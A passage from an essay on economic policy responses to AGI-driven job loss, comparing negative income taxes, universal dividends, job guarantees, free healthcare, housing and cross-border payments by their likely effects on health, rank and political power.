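In September 2026 Google DeepMind launched an institute to study what should follow AGI, including how to give everyone a stake in the growth (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the institute by Jacobs and Imas (2026), evaluates eleven policies by their effects on democratic power and people's welfare, their feasibility, and whether they would work in several possible futures, but does not include health as a separate criterion.

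A Google DeepMind paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares 24 measures using an automated evaluation by multiple agents. It favours a negative income tax as the choice governments would be least likely to regret, along with targeted industrial policy. A negative income tax pays people who earn little, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. For example, the payment might be $20,000 for someone with no earnings and fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned. A person earning $20,000 would then have $30,000 in total, and the payment would end at earnings of $40,000.

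This would cost much less than giving everyone $20,000, and it would go to the people whose health is most likely to improve with extra income. It would also pay out automatically when someone lost their job. But cash has done little for the health of American adults so far, so a ranking based on health might put free medical care first.

Growiec and colleagues measure how widely incomes and capital are spread. They don't measure health either, and they deliberately take no position on what inequality does to people. A policy can therefore look good on their measure and still be bad for health. For example, when foreigners own a country's AI, the profits leave the country and inequality among its residents may fall, even though those residents have less to live on.

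Their measure can also understate what a basic income does. How much an equal payment lowers the Gini coefficient depends on the size of the payment, although they say that the effect is slight and that the spread of incomes doesn't change. In a country where half the people have $20,000 and half have $80,000, giving everyone another $30,000 lowers the coefficient from 0.30 to about 0.19, while the gap remains $60,000. A researcher would then expect health to improve if they predicted it from the coefficient, but not if they used the gap in dollars.

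### Existing benefits or new jobs?

Matt Bruenig, who runs the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, argues that governments already know how to help people who lose their jobs to AI. In a poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, 54% of Americans wanted the response to AI unemployment to focus on well-paid new jobs, while 17% wanted direct income support. In *AI could destroy the labor market*, Bruenig (2026) was struck less by these answers than by the assumption behind such questions that AI requires a new kind of policy.

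The case for this position is strong. About half of Americans have no job at any given time, because they are children, retired, ill, studying or caring for someone, and rich countries have long supported such people. The usual objections to more generous support are that it costs too much and discourages work. *We may miss the sweatshops*, another article in The Argument, points out that automation weakens both objections, because there would be more output to share and less need for people's labour.

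The OpenResearch trial gives a sense of how much the second objection matters. According to *On the UBI Paper*, each dollar that participants received reduced their household's other income by at least 21 cents. That matters today because people are producing less, but it would hardly matter in an economy where machines did most of the work.

Another reason to use the existing system is that laid-off workers need money quickly, since deaths after a plant closure rise most in the first year. An unemployment office that already has their records can pay them within weeks, while a new fund or jobs agency could take years to set up. But the American system has serious gaps. For instance, many workers get health insurance through their employer and can lose it along with their job.

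Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, started the Economic Dignity Lab at Georgetown University this year (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In *On AI* (2026), he agrees that the government should share very large gains from AI, but he wants full employment to be the goal. He has four objections to plans that give everyone an equal payment or stake.

Sperling mainly objects that these plans undervalue the purpose and social contact that people get from work. When Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him that cheques would cost less than work programmes, he chose the programmes because he thought unemployed people needed their self-respect as well as food. Sperling also cites evidence that long-term unemployed people have worse physical and mental health and die earlier.

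He adds that high demand for workers gives them the power to bargain for higher wages, which a payment does not. Equal payments could also use up the money for creating jobs, since $12,000 for every American would cost as much as 68 million jobs at $60,000 a year. Finally, he objects that such plans miss the chance to create good jobs in care and other areas where the country needs more help.

Sperling also thinks taxpayers will support a programme for longer if they believe its recipients are contributing. He wants the government to recognise and reward unpaid care as work. He isn't calling for harsh work requirements, which he says cause disabled people and carers to lose assistance. The poll suggests that he understands voters better than Bruenig does. On the power view, public support matters a great deal to people who have no other way to defend their incomes.

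The health evidence for guaranteed jobs is weaker than Sperling suggests. He notes that young men in the Civilian Conservation Corps, a work programme of the 1930s, went on to live longer. Anna Aizer and colleagues found that those who stayed in it longer also grew taller. But the corps gave them food, housing and medical care, and sent most of their pay to their families, so the findings support the view that resources improve health as much as the view that work does.

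A better test took place in Marienthal, the village where Jahoda had studied unemployment. In 2020 the Austrian authorities began offering a job to every long-term unemployed resident. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had higher incomes, more structure to their days and a stronger sense of being valued, but no better physical health. The pilot was small and short, so it could have missed a slow improvement in health.

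The disagreement matters most if AI eventually does nearly every job better than people can. A guaranteed job might then feel like make-work, and giving people money would be more honest. Sperling's plan would still make sense if people kept wanting human carers and teachers, as Imas expects. It would also make sense if machines took many years to replace everyone, because there would be useful work in the meantime. The government can pay benefits straight away and create care jobs gradually, as long as it can afford both.

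Kasy and Lehner (2026), in *Welfare for the 21st century*, point out that neither a basic income nor a job guarantee requires people to show that they have paid into the system, searched for work or used up their savings. Officials therefore have less reason to monitor recipients. On the rank view, less monitoring could matter for health, because being judged by someone with power over your income resembles the kind of threat that raises cortisol in experiments.

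### Cash or healthcare?

Sarah Miller, who led the health research in the OpenResearch trial, says governments that want to improve health should choose policies aimed directly at it. The trial supports this advice, as does the finding that a dollar spent on Medicaid increases care much more than a dollar given as cash. Using AI revenue to insure everyone would probably prevent more deaths in the United States than spending the same amount on a dividend.

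But better health is only one reason to give people money. Swedish lottery winners were more satisfied with their lives for many years, even though their health did not improve. People also know things about their own needs that officials don't. A mother, for example, may need a car repair more than another medical appointment.

Kasy and Lehner make a related point, using the standard economic assumption that people already make the best choices they can. If so, small changes in their behaviour after a reform make little difference to how well off they are, and the benefit comes from the extra money itself. A payment can therefore be worthwhile even if a trial finds no change in diet or doctor's visits, though this would be a poor argument for cash as a health policy.

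The cash trials may overstate what a universal dividend would do for health. *On the UBI Paper* notes that recipients became richer relative to the people around them as well as in absolute terms. If everyone got the payment, nobody would move up in rank. Both the extra money and the higher rank could have improved recipients' physical health, but it didn't improve. A permanent payment might do more than a temporary one.

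The timing of payments is easier to get right. Paying a dividend monthly would probably prevent some deaths like those that followed large lump sums among the Eastern Cherokee and in Alaska.

### Policies that serve several views

Free healthcare paid for by taxing the owners of AI has the widest support. It helps on the resources view because poor people can get treatment, and on the rank view because the tax narrows the gap. If the service is good enough for rich people to use it too, they have a reason to defend it, which is what supporters of the power view want. It also provides care jobs for as long as patients want people to look after them. It would not remove the health gradient, which persists in Sweden and Scotland, but it has the best evidence of saving lives of any of the proposals.

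Building homes gets less attention than a dividend in writing about AI, but it may be almost as important, because landlords could otherwise collect part of any dividend through higher rents. With more homes, the same dividend buys more, and the poorest tenants are less likely to lose their homes.

Other policies help on one view and do harm on another:

| Policy | Who would support it | Who would object |
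|---|---|---|
| Equal dividend that costs the owners nothing | Resources view | Rank view, if distance matters, and power view |
| Tax on the rich that funds nothing useful | Rank view, if distance matters, and power view | Resources view, if it reduces output |
| Guaranteed jobs with low status and little control | Work view | Rank view |
| Slowing automation to protect jobs | Work view | Resources view |
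| One state fund that owns most AI companies | Resources view | Power view, if politicians escape public control |

There is little evidence that a bigger gap at the top harms people who have enough, so the first dividend is unlikely to damage health through envy. The danger is that the owners might use their wealth to get it cancelled. The evidence makes the objection to low-status jobs more serious. Many of the advantages of work, such as structure and respect, depend on what the job is like, and the Whitehall studies linked low control at work to heart disease. A guaranteed job that people could refuse without losing their income would be safer than one they had to accept.

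Some of these choices also depend on how much AI changes the economy, which is why Dynan and colleagues look for policies that would work in several scenarios. The AI company Anthropic takes a similar approach with nine groups of policy ideas, from training and faster building permits to tax and social services. Universal health insurance and quick, generous unemployment benefits would be useful even if AI had only a modest effect on the economy. A fund that owned most of the country's chips would be much harder to justify in that case.

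### Payments across borders

Most of these plans would share a country's gains only with its own citizens. A dividend for Americans would not help a garment worker in Bangladesh who lost her job to a machine, although the same money would almost certainly save more lives if it were spent there.

The sums needed are small compared with the possible gains from AI. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, by the World Bank's count. If they live in households of five, giving each household $1,000 a year would cost about $160 billion a year. In the economists' forecasts, rapid AI progress would make the American economy $11 trillion larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be, and the payments would equal about 1.5% of that gain. The Kenyan results suggest that the payments would have to continue, and that some of the money should go to clinics and staff.

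It is harder to say who would make such payments. Growiec and colleagues note that capital owners can move their assets to countries with lower taxes, so both a basic income and shared ownership would work better if governments coordinated. They cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that if machines could do all the work, the world would need a global basic income. No institution can tax the whole world to fund one, and voters in rich countries have often been reluctant to pay for much smaller amounts of foreign aid.

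Poorer countries have some options that don't depend on generosity. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to base companies' contributions to a national fund on their sales in that country, so they would gain less by moving abroad. India could then collect money from an American AI company because Indians use its products. A country with very few customers would raise much less this way, and a company might threaten to withdraw its services.

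A government can also buy shares in foreign AI companies through its own wealth fund, as Norway already does with foreign companies through its oil fund. Trammell and Ho point out that a shareholder gets dividends wherever the company operates, while a tax authority cannot count on collecting tax from a company that operates abroad. But the countries where the money would save the most lives have little to invest, and the shares will become harder to afford if AI makes these companies far more valuable. Donors could give these countries shares now, while prices are still relatively low.
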